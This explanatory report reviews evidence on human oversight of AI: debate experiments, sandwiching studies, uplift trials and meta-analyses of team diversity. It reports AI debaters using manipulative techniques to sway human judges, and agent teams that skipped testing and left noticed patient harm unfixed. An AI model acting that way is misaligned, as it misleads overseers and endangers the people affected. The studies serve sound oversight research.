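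Statisticians disagree about how useful it is to calculate size and sign errors. *Beyond Power Calculations* recommends the calculations for researchers who work with noisy data and small samples. But Gelman (2016), in *more on my paper with john carlin on type m and type s errors*, says he would not typically use them, because he does not want to summarise results by significance. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since *Beyond Power Calculations* urges researchers to do the calculations before and after collecting data. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the calculations don't help researchers design studies or interpret results, and that researchers should instead test whether an effect exceeds some minimum size.

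That alternative suits an institution that knows what a procedure costs. A company that needs a gain of at least 3 points to justify using panels could test whether the gain exceeds 3 points. It would need an even larger study, because a true gain of 5 points is only 2 points above that minimum. The exaggeration ratio is still a useful warning for readers of a published result, but it depends on a guess about the true effect. A reader who expects effects of 20 points will see little reason to worry.

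### Four detective stories

Published experiments on AI debate can be as short of test cases as the insurer's study, which had only ten errors to find. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a manipulative technique:

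- building later arguments around the facts it had presented first
- reasoning fallaciously
- using impressive jargon
- padding the argument with extra words

Manipulation shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 points towards the side that used it, with an interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. Each estimate rests on only 72 to 76 people who saw that technique, plus a shared comparison group, and all four are close to the average, so the lack of significance doesn't show that the techniques fail individually. The study can show that these techniques work as a set, but it can't rank them.

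The 68 debates came from only four stories, which varied widely in difficulty. Among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, 72% identified the culprit in a story about a missing quarterback, but only 29% did in one about a missing briefcase. A study that used only two stories could therefore make people look like good judges of AI debates or worse than chance, depending on whether the stories happened to be easy or hard.

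Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < .001). But the speaking order was fixed within each story. The truthful side spoke first in the two stories that people found easiest, the quarterback story and one about a diamond necklace, and second in the other two. Even if order made no difference, the two easiest stories would have ended up with the same order one time in three. The p-value is based on a comparison of 369 people, but for this question the study compares only two stories with two others. Swapping the order within each story would have solved the problem without extra participants.

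The 8.6-point shift is more secure, because the researchers gave the manipulation to each side in turn within every story. However, they kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, and they rewrote any that failed. This is a sensible way to find out whether people can be manipulated, but the shift is probably larger than an average attempt would produce.

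Manipulation also seems to have helped only the side that spoke second. With no manipulation, 70.8% of judges chose the side that spoke first. That share was 66.9% when the first side used a manipulative technique and 49.7% when the second side did. However, only 72 people judged unmanipulated debates, so this pattern needs a larger comparison group before anyone relies on it.

Liu and colleagues preregistered the study and list their departures from the plan. One was to exclude people who read faster than 400 words a minute, which removed 29 of the 400 who finished. The rule is reasonable, and readers can judge it because the original plan is public.

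Carro and colleagues spread their questions over 100 claims, so one odd item affects their results less. But the claims cover only ten technologies, and no experts in those fields checked them. One claim, scored as true, is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ. A participant who marked it false may have known more about the subject than one who marked it true.

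### When small studies agree

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had already compared debate with consultancy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease in 896 sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The 896 sessions provide less evidence than 896 separate people would, but debate's 10-point advantage is in the same direction as the later result.

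Two small studies that agree should count for more than one, but how much more depends on their power. If a procedure does nothing, a study has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the procedure's favour. If the procedure works, that result is 32 times as likely in a study with 80% power, but less than four times as likely in one with 9% power. Two independent studies with such results therefore raise the odds that the procedure works about a thousandfold if each has 80% power, but only about thirteenfold if each has 9%.

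Selective publication weakens this further. Suppose many laboratories ran the 72-panel study with a true improvement of 5 points, and journals printed only the significant results. The published studies would nearly all favour the new procedure and would agree well with each other, but on average they would put the improvement at about 19 points. It is some reassurance that disappointing results do get published in this field. According to Carro and colleagues, early experiments by Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer reading questions, and Kenton and colleagues found that debate had no consistent benefit over answering directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

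The two studies also differ on who benefits from debate. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by a significant 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and by a non-significant 4.7 points among sceptics, but the difference between the two groups was not itself significant (p = .13). In the later study, the people who gained most from debate were those who had started with the wrong belief. Neither study had enough people to settle the question, and a company that used either one to choose overseers by their prior beliefs would be relying largely on chance.

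Studies can also agree because they share a design. In both studies, the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier comparisons with the same feature. How often the consultant is wrong has a large effect on the result. In Rahman and colleagues' sessions, people were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people had reacted the same way to a more reliable consultant, consultancy would have matched debate's 70.1% accuracy with a consultant that was right about 70% of the time, and exceeded it with one that was right more often.

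A hospital whose software is right 95% of the time can't conclude from these studies that adding an opposing AI system would improve its overall accuracy. The studies are more relevant if the hospital is mainly worried about the 5% of cases in which the software is wrong, because people with a single adviser did worst when that adviser was wrong.

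## Whether results carry over from the experiment to the job

A result can be too large to be due to chance and still not hold for other people, tasks or AI systems. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic reported that people working with an unreliable chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people alone, an encouraging early result for oversight. Later work suggests that part of this gain depended on which questions were asked and on how little the chatbot knew.

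### Eight people and a chatbot

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used a design called sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers pick a task at which the AI system is better than the participants but worse than experts, and see whether the participants can get reliable answers from the system without expert help. This setup simulates, on a small scale, a future in which AI systems know more than the people supervising them.

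Five people answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which needed specialised knowledge. Another five answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then 100 different ones without it.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
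|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, using the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the chatbot, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The figures for participants cover only eight of the ten, because Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who did so well without help that sandwiching no longer made sense. Working alone, those two scored 84% and 89%, each higher than the other four in their group scored when they voted with the chatbot's help. Each was the best of only five people, so they might score a little lower on a second test. But an insurer would want to find and hire such people, and choosing the right reviewer might help it more than buying reviewers an assistant.

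Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which few overseers do. Even so, they were overconfident. When the exam group's vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scoring allowed, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

### Knowing the answer or trusting the chatbot

The participants described clever ways of questioning the chatbot, such as asking about each option separately and looking for contradictions. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) checked the transcripts to see whether these methods explained the participants' success. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people often answered the questions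 they knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest.

Rough arithmetic shows that the whole gain could come from people deferring to the chatbot on questions they can't answer, though the transcripts can't prove this, because hard questions probably lead to both long conversations and wrong answers. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would be expected to score 57.2%. The chatbot, asked plainly, also scored 57.2%. If the person defers to it on the 57% of questions they don't know, the pair will score 43% + 57% × 57.2%, or about 76%, and the real pairs scored 75.4%. The reality was surely less tidy, since people misjudge what they know and the chatbot may do worse on questions that people find hard.

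Nobody in this calculation checks anything the chatbot wrote. The pair does better than the chatbot alone only because the person knows some things that the chatbot doesn't. If a newer chatbot knows those things too, the pair will score the same as the chatbot alone, and all of the chatbot's errors will get through.

The story questions are more encouraging. Participants couldn't already know the answers, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between a conversation's length and its success. Participants said they asked the chatbot for quotations and looked them up in the text. That is real checking, and the insurer's reviewers could do the same because they have the claims file next to the summary. Someone who has to judge an AI system's legal reasoning without such a file is more like the exam group.

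Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In one, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers had arranged for the model's own answer to be right on three of the four questions. People scored 55% at first and 69% after the conversation, which was significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's answer every time. Others, who read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%.

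Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the model's own answer was wrong. According to the longer 2025 version of the paper, participants reached the right answer in 72 of these cases. In 20 of the 72, the model had given a different answer during the conversation. In another 40, or about one in five of all 192 cases, participants found the right answer by drawing out contradictions or piecing together what the model told them. Recchia and colleagues report that people who had read both sides' arguments did better on these questions, although the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall.

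The other experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched each one online for about 20 minutes, or roughly 1,700 hours in total. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points worth looking into. They scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, no better than the 75% GPT-4 scored alone.

Doing their own research made people more confident in the AI system's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. The list didn't help much, perhaps because, in experts' judgement, only 39% of its points on the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one. But the participants were amateurs in difficult subjects, and GPT-4 made only 12 errors for them to find. A lawyer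 checking the contract questions might have done far better.

### What researchers worry about

An experiment with 106 people is close to the usual size. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had measured, or were measuring, how much AI systems change what people can do (uplift). The researchers' 16 studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. All but one were randomised. Most were about uplift rather than oversight, but the researchers' concerns apply to both.

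The AI system may change during the study. A researcher preparing a cybersecurity experiment noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches every participant at the same time, the comparison between groups is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of two systems. If it reaches one group earlier than the other, the update could cause the difference between them. The insurer can avoid this by storing its 40 summaries before the experiment starts. A company testing people who watch a live AI agent needs the developer to agree to keep one version running unchanged.

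The control group may use AI when it isn't supposed to. In a drug trial, patients who don't get the drug usually can't obtain it elsewhere, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Suppose an AI assistant really helps reviewers catch 10 more errors in every 100. If 30% of the control group secretly use a chatbot and benefit just as much, the measured gain will shrink to 7, and the study will need about twice as many people to detect it. Some researchers lend participants restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to cheating. Results from longer, more realistic studies carry over better to the job, but these studies also leave more time for cheating, which weakens the comparison between the groups.

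People's skill with AI also changes. One interviewee expected little benefit for a complete novice, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Practice might teach an overseer where the system tends to fail, but it might also lead them to stop looking for failures because they learn that these are rare.

Finally, a study may not measure what the decision-maker needs to know. Studies usually measure how well people do with current AI systems, but a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know how well people will do over the next few years, as they get better at using it. The participants may also differ from the people the researcher wants to learn about. One researcher interested in lawyers recruited law students because lawyers' time cost too much. The insurer has the same problem, because it has planted errors of the kind its current system makes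 but will use the winning procedure on the next system's errors.

Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs, because changes that strengthen a study in one respect often weaken it in another. Their interviews show what researchers find difficult but don't measure how much each problem distorts the results. Only 16 of the 53 people they approached took part, and one of those worked at an AI company.

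### How much depends on the task and the people

Pooling many experiments gives a better idea of how widely results vary. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Nearly 98% of the variation in the second comparison came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

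Much of the variation depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Cabrera and colleagues used the same interface, the same source of participants and equally accurate AI advice in different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. A study of only one of these tasks would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

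Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, overseers may be poor at judging when to trust systems that outperform them. But an overseer can reduce harm even while lowering average accuracy. Suppose an AI system gets 95 cases in 100 right, and an overseer corrects three of its five errors but wrongly reverses four good decisions. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94%. But if a needless reversal does one unit of harm and a missed error does ten, total harm falls from 50 units to 24. If an experiment measured only accuracy, this overseer would appear to have made things worse.

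The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new studies, extract the results and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. As in the 2024 analysis, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some errors in the data are likely, but the agreement with the older analysis is reassuring.

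Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that measured the AI alone. The rest can show that an AI system helps people but not that people improve on the AI, which an institution paying for oversight needs to know. Researchers who run oversight experiments should report what would have happened if every participant had accepted every output. This takes no extra work when they already know the right answers.

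Results may also depend on who takes part. In the newer analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Many oversight experiments recruit people online, so they may underestimate how much trained staff would gain. However, the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat such comparisons as exploratory.

The experiments also give people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reread all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice, and participants never found out which of their answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback, and their results tended to be better, by an estimated 0.34 standard deviations (with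 an uncertainty range from just below zero to 0.69). The contrast was clearest when the AI explained its answers. In those experiments, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone if participants got feedback, but did worse if they didn't. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so some other difference between the experiments could explain the results.

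Jobs also differ in how much feedback workers get. Airport screeners learn at once whether they caught a fake weapon, but a claims reviewer may never hear that a summary left out the decisive fact. An experiment without feedback could model the reviewer's job fairly well but the screener's poorly.

### Professionals in an artificial job

Using professionals as participants removes only some of these doubts. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a European Commission experiment on hiring and lending. The 1,411 participants, human-resources and banking staff from Italy and Germany, each made 12 choices between two applicants. Some had no help, some had a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.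 Participants followed the fair system no more often than the generic one, although the researchers had told them what each system did, including that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. With the fair system they showed no gender preference, and with the generic system they favoured men. This is a warning for institutions that hope to satisfy Article 14 by telling overseers about a system's biases.

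But these professionals didn't follow either system very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine, rather than automation bias. The 27 radiologists reading mammograms relied on the AI too much. A training course designed to make radiologists more sceptical of AI could therefore be useless or harmful in a personnel department.

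The job was artificial. The "employees" were members of the public who had spent five minutes adding up numbers, and participants in the hiring version were paid according to how many sums the person they chose had completed. In follow-up sessions, some of the professionals found the set-up relevant to their work but questioned the list of applicant characteristics and the form of the AI's advice. They also said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. The experiment didn't include an employer, whereas in a real bank, company policy might make people follow the AI far more often or hardly at all.

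### From academic journals to government offices

Breast screening was a single case of a tool losing its apparent advantage in ordinary use. With nudges, researchers can measure the average drop across many trials. A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a clearer letter or a reminder, that leaves people free to choose as before. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared 26 trials from academic journals with 126 trials by two teams that run nudges for American governments. These teams had kept a record of every trial, including the disappointing ones.

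In the trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisation wanted by 8.7 percentage points on average. In the government trials, the average was 1.4 points. In the version of their paper published in 2022, DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by low statistical power, explains about 70% of the gap, so the difficulty of doing things well in a large bureaucracy does not seem to be the main cause. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. For instance, academics more often approached people in person, while the government teams relied more on letters and emails.

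So about 5 of the 7.3 points by which effects seemed to shrink between research and practice were probably never real. The median group had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the government ones, so a journal trial usually needed a large estimate to reach significance. Experience helped people correct for this. Forecasters' median prediction for the government results was 4 points, but those who ran nudges for a living predicted 1.95.

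Nobody has made a comparison like this for oversight procedures, and dividing every published gain by six would be a mistake. The two sets of trials tested different nudges, and a nudge that moves taxpayers has little in common with a rule about who speaks first in a review meeting. The comparison is more useful for showing an institution where to look for exaggeration. Before asking how its own staff differ from the participants, the institution should ask whether it would have heard about the study if the result had been disappointing. Recchia and colleagues preregistered their experiments and published results that contradicted their hypotheses, so their estimates should need less discounting.

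### AI systems standing in for people

In 2019 Irving and Askell wanted people to play the part of AI systems that did not exist yet. Some researchers now want AI systems to play the human participants instead. A simulated overseer costs very little, never gets tired and can start again with no memory of the last attempt. If simulated people behaved like real ones, the insurer could test a hundred procedures in an afternoon.

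The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed were more cautious. They saw AI agents as useful in pilot studies, where an agent might find an ambiguous instruction or a loophole in the scoring before any paid participant does. But agents may use different strategies from people, and Paskov and colleagues recommend using such trials to help design a study, not as findings. Debate experiments by Carro and colleagues directly support this caution, because people corrected their judgements after reading a debate but weaker AI judges did not.

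Giving AI models invented identities doesn't make them differ in the way people do. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) built teams from small AI models and assigned each member an age, gender, ethnicity and type of occupation. These identities lowered accuracy by 1.35 points in teams of equals and by 0.3 points in teams with a leader. The result is weak evidence about mixed teams of people, because telling a model that it is a retired manual worker doesn't give it what such a worker has learned, and every member of the team is still the same model.

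The shared model also makes a large simulated sample less informative than its size suggests. The formula for panels of judges applies too. If the errors of any two simulated overseers have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand of them provide about as much information as two independent ones. To find out whether simulation works, researchers would have to run many comparisons on both AI systems and people, and check whether the same procedures win with both. The human results would have to be new, because published ones may be in a model's training data.

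Teams of AI agents are worth studying for their own sake because companies increasingly use them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude models write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch nearly all cases and keep costs down, but could not fully do both. A single agent usually gave more weight to catching cases, while a team of nine copies, one managing and eight programming, often produced software that missed more.

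The cause appeared to be diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed harm to patients, they were less likely to fix it. Reviewing each other's work didn't reliably help, and a group chat helped only with some models. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, helped with most models. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements to this arrangement worked with all five models.

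The experiment adds little to the evidence about whether an insurer should name a safety lead in each of its human review teams, because its results did not carry over well even from one Claude model to another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Naming a lead is still a plausible idea for human teams. Srinivasan and colleagues took it partly from research on human bystanders, and Gaube and colleagues had noticed that two overseers of a hiring system might each leave the job to the other.

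Results from other AI teams seem to show the opposite. In experiments by Muralidharan and colleagues, teams of equals that voted beat teams whose leader had the final say by about 5 points on average. But those leaders answered quiz questions for their teams, while the safety lead looked for dangers that nobody else had been assigned. A human safety lead would differ from both. People can resent a colleague's authority or relax because somebody else is now responsible, and a manager in a hurry can overrule the lead. The insurer could test whether a lead helps by naming one in a random half of its teams and planting the same errors in every team's work.

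## Whether diverse teams perform better

NIST recommends diverse teams but cites no evidence that they catch more errors. Researchers have compared mixed and uniform teams since the 1960s, mostly outside AI. When researchers pool these studies, the average link between diversity and performance is close to zero, although theory and some individual studies suggest that diversity should help a great deal.

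### Random problem solvers against the best

Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known theoretical argument for diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants and can hire either 20 top scorers or 20 people at random. They ran a computer simulation to find out when the random group would do better.

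Each problem solver in the simulation is a simple procedure that searches for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the point one step ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries four steps, then eleven, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher value. In a group, each member starts where the previous one stopped, and the group stops when no member can improve on the result.

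Groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, and groups of ten random solvers reached 94.53. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page summarized the result as "diversity trumps ability." *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that a brief to the US Supreme Court cited the work in support of diversity in the armed forces.

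In this simulation, solvers chosen at random were nearly as able as the best ones. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. Human overseers differ far more. In Anthropic's chatbot experiment, most participants averaged a little over 50% without help, but two scored above 80%.

The solvers also never move to a worse answer, so a group keeps every improvement that any member finds. People don't reliably keep improvements. In the AI debate experiments, discussion moved about as many people to a wrong answer as to a right one.

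Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the simulation. It assumes that no solver makes an answer worse, that no solver always finds the best answer, that some solver can improve any answer that is not the best, and that one solver is better than all the rest. Under these assumptions, a large enough random group will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that this conclusion is little more than a restatement of the assumptions. She illustrates the proof with a die that picks one of six solvers on each roll. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six solvers, who together always find the best answer. Rolling 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 will almost certainly produce 50 copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The first group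 wins because it contains every solver, including the best one. An employer choosing among real applicants can't hire 50 copies of one person, and if it could, the copies would presumably divide up the work.

Thompson also reran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the median random group, so Thompson attributed the original result to randomness. Grim and colleagues disagree, citing later work which found diverse groups that regularly beat random ones. In their own replication, with groups of nine, the random group won on 97.6% of 1,000 random landscapes.

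But Grim and colleagues found a different problem with using random landscapes. A solver that does well on one random landscape is no more likely to do well on the next, so the "best" solvers are merely the luckiest, whereas an expert should be good at new problems of the same kind. When they made the landscapes smoother, so that nearby points had similar values, ability began to carry over from one landscape to another, and groups of the best solvers typically beat more diverse groups. Diverse groups could regain their advantage when other features changed, such as how the group worked together or how many kinds of solver were available.

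Skill at checking test items probably carries over to real ones. Airport screeners who spotted more fictional weapons also caught more real ones, which would be unlikely if good scores were luck. An employer should therefore be reluctant to pass over strong checkers for the sake of variety. The employer can't learn from the simulation how much variety is worth. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

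### Averages and votes

A second argument for diversity concerns numerical estimates. Suppose two overseers estimate how many of 100 AI-written summaries contain an error. One says 40, the other says 60, and the truth is 45. Their squared errors are 25 and 225, an average of 125. The group's estimate is the mean, 50, which has a squared error of only 25. The difference is exactly the spread of the estimates, since each is 10 away from the mean and 10² is 100:

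group's squared error = average squared error − spread of the estimates

25 = 125 − 100

This holds for any set of estimates, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates. But more spread does not necessarily mean less error. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the two terms on the right depend on the same estimates and usually change together. If the second overseer says 80 instead of 60, the spread rises from 100 to 400, but the average squared error rises from 125 to 625, so the group's squared error rises from 25 to 225. If the second overseer stays at 60 and the first says 30 instead of 40, the spread also rises, to 225, but the group's error falls to zero. Adding somebody with a different view helps when that view pulls the mean towards the truth. Romaniega acknowledges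 that Page himself has warned against choosing the most diverse group without regard to accuracy.

For yes-or-no judgements, what matters is how the members' mistakes overlap. Take three voters who are each right on 70% of cases:

| How their mistakes overlap | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| All three are wrong on the same cases | 70% |
| Their mistakes are independent | 78% |
| No two are ever wrong on the same case | 100% |
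| Whenever one is wrong, exactly one other is too | 55% |

In the last row, each pair of voters shares a blind spot covering 15% of cases, so the majority is wrong 45% of the time. These voters make more varied mistakes than the voters in the first row, but any one of them deciding alone would be wrong less often than the majority.

Both arguments are about differences in what people get wrong. The mathematics doesn't show whether people of different ages, sexes or professions differ in this way. A retired nurse and a young accountant may both miss an omission in a fluent summary because neither thought to open the file.

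### Why differences can hurt

Social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel and others developed in the 1970s, holds that people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to and tend to favour members of those groups. In a mixed team, this can lead to distrust, poor communication or open conflict. Hong and Page acknowledged in their original paper that groups of people with different identities often have more conflict and less mutual respect and trust.

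How much diversity harms a team may depend on how its members' differences line up. If the two engineers in a team of four are young men and the two lawyers are older women, then age, sex and profession all divide the team into the same two pairs. Researchers call this kind of division a faultline. *Demographic Faultlines* pooled data on 4,366 teams and found that diversity of sex and race strengthened faultlines more than diversity of professional background did.

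Most researchers now expect diversity to help teams in some ways and harm them in others. Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects*, assess two decades of research against the categorisation-elaboration model, which holds that diversity can help a team by getting members to exchange and work through more information, and can harm it by dividing them into camps. So far, there is more support for the harmful process than for the helpful one. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues, in *It's about the process, not the product*, pooled results from 38,304 teams and linked demographic diversity to more division into camps, but not to more exchange of information.

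A model in which diversity both helps and hurts team performance is hard to refute, because it fits a positive, negative or zero result equally well. Researchers can test it only if they predict in advance which effect will be stronger, and where.

### Two decades of meta-analyses

Individual studies disagree. One linked ethnic diversity in US federal agencies to better performance, and another linked it to worse. Joshi and Roh, in *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research* (2009), reviewed the studies done in real organisations since 1992. About 60% of the reported effects were not significant, 20% were significantly positive and 20% significantly negative. If diversity made no difference, chance would produce only about 2.5% in each direction, so diversity was probably related to performance in many of these teams.

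*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) summarises ten earlier meta-analyses from 2001 to 2021, including Horwitz and Horwitz's *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (2007), before presenting a new one. The table gives the main correlations. Those in some rows are corrected for measurement error, which makes them slightly larger.

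| Meta-analysis | Effects pooled | Link between diversity and performance |
|---|---|---|
| Webber and Donahue, 2001 | 45 | None significant |
| Peeters and colleagues, 2006 | 28 | Negative for differences in agreeableness (−0.12) and conscientiousness (−0.24) |
| Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007 | 78 | Positive for task-related diversity (0.10), not significant for demographic |
| Joshi and Roh, 2009 | 117 | Positive for task-related diversity (0.04), negative for gender, ethnicity and age (−0.03) |
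| Hülsheger and colleagues, 2009 | 23 | Positive for job-related diversity (0.15), negative for background (−0.13) |
| Stahl and colleagues, 2010 | 108 | Cultural diversity: not significant for performance (−0.02), positive for creativity (0.16) |
| Bell and colleagues, 2011 | 323 | Positive for professional background, negative for gender and ethnicity, all about 0.1 or less |
| Van Dijk and colleagues, 2012 | 612 | Positive for job-related diversity (0.05), not significant for demographic (−0.02) |
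| Wei and colleagues, 2015 | 345 | Positive for variety within a team (0.07), not significant for other measures |
| Triana and colleagues, 2021 | 280 | None for personality, values and culture (−0.01) |

Differences in people's jobs and training tend to be linked to slightly better performance, while demographic differences show a link that is near zero or slightly negative. The reviews draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent reviews would be. Some of the largest figures come from the two smallest pools of data, where chance can inflate results the most.

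### The 2024 meta-analysis

Wallrich and colleagues tried to do this more thoroughly. A journal accepted their plan before they began systematic data collection, which made it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the results. They searched in 13 languages and collected 2,638 correlations from 615 reports, each between one kind of diversity and one measure of team performance. They left out nearly all student teams, as well as studies whose typical team had fewer than three members or more than 25.

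They sorted diversity into three kinds. Demographic diversity mostly meant gender and age. Cognitive diversity included personality and values, but most of the data concerned education level and degree subject. Job-related diversity mostly meant people's function in the organisation and how long they had been there.

| Kind of diversity | Correlations | Average, with 95% interval | Range expected to contain 80% of true correlations |
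|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,638 | 0.024 (0.015 to 0.033) | −0.167 to 0.215 |
| Demographic | 1,105 | 0.014 (0.001 to 0.026) | −0.178 to 0.205 |
| Cognitive | 747 | 0.020 (0.001 to 0.039) | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Job-related | 786 | 0.042 (0.025 to 0.058) | −0.150 to 0.233 |

All the average correlations are significantly above zero but significantly below 0.1, the minimum that Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance to call substantial.

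At a correlation of 0.024, one kind of diversity accounts for under 0.1% (0.024²) of the variation in team performance. The scores of the insurer's review teams have a standard deviation of two errors out of ten. If the link is causal and applies to these teams, a team one standard deviation more diverse than average would catch about 0.05 more errors out of every ten, or one more in every 200.

A study would need about 13,600 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation this small. With 100 teams, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant, which is eight times the average correlation. When a study of that size finds a significant benefit, either the link was unusually strong in those teams or the estimate is too high.

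### What the average hides

A near-zero average doesn't show that diversity never matters, because the true correlations vary (last column of the table). If they follow a bell curve, the overall 80% range implies a standard deviation of about 0.15. About 56% of true correlations would then be positive and the rest negative. Roughly three in ten would be above 0.1 and two in ten below −0.1. The insurer would catch about 0.4 more errors out of ten at the top of the 80% range and about 0.3 fewer at the bottom.

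Only 1.7% of the variation in the correlations lay between one sample of teams and another, while 91.7% lay between different correlations from the same sample. The 56% figure therefore doesn't mean that diverse teams do better in 56% of workplaces and worse in the rest. In the same company, mixed ages might go with higher sales and mixed professions with lower ratings from the boss. Whether a diverse team performs better depends on which differences and which results a manager has in mind, as well as on the workplace.

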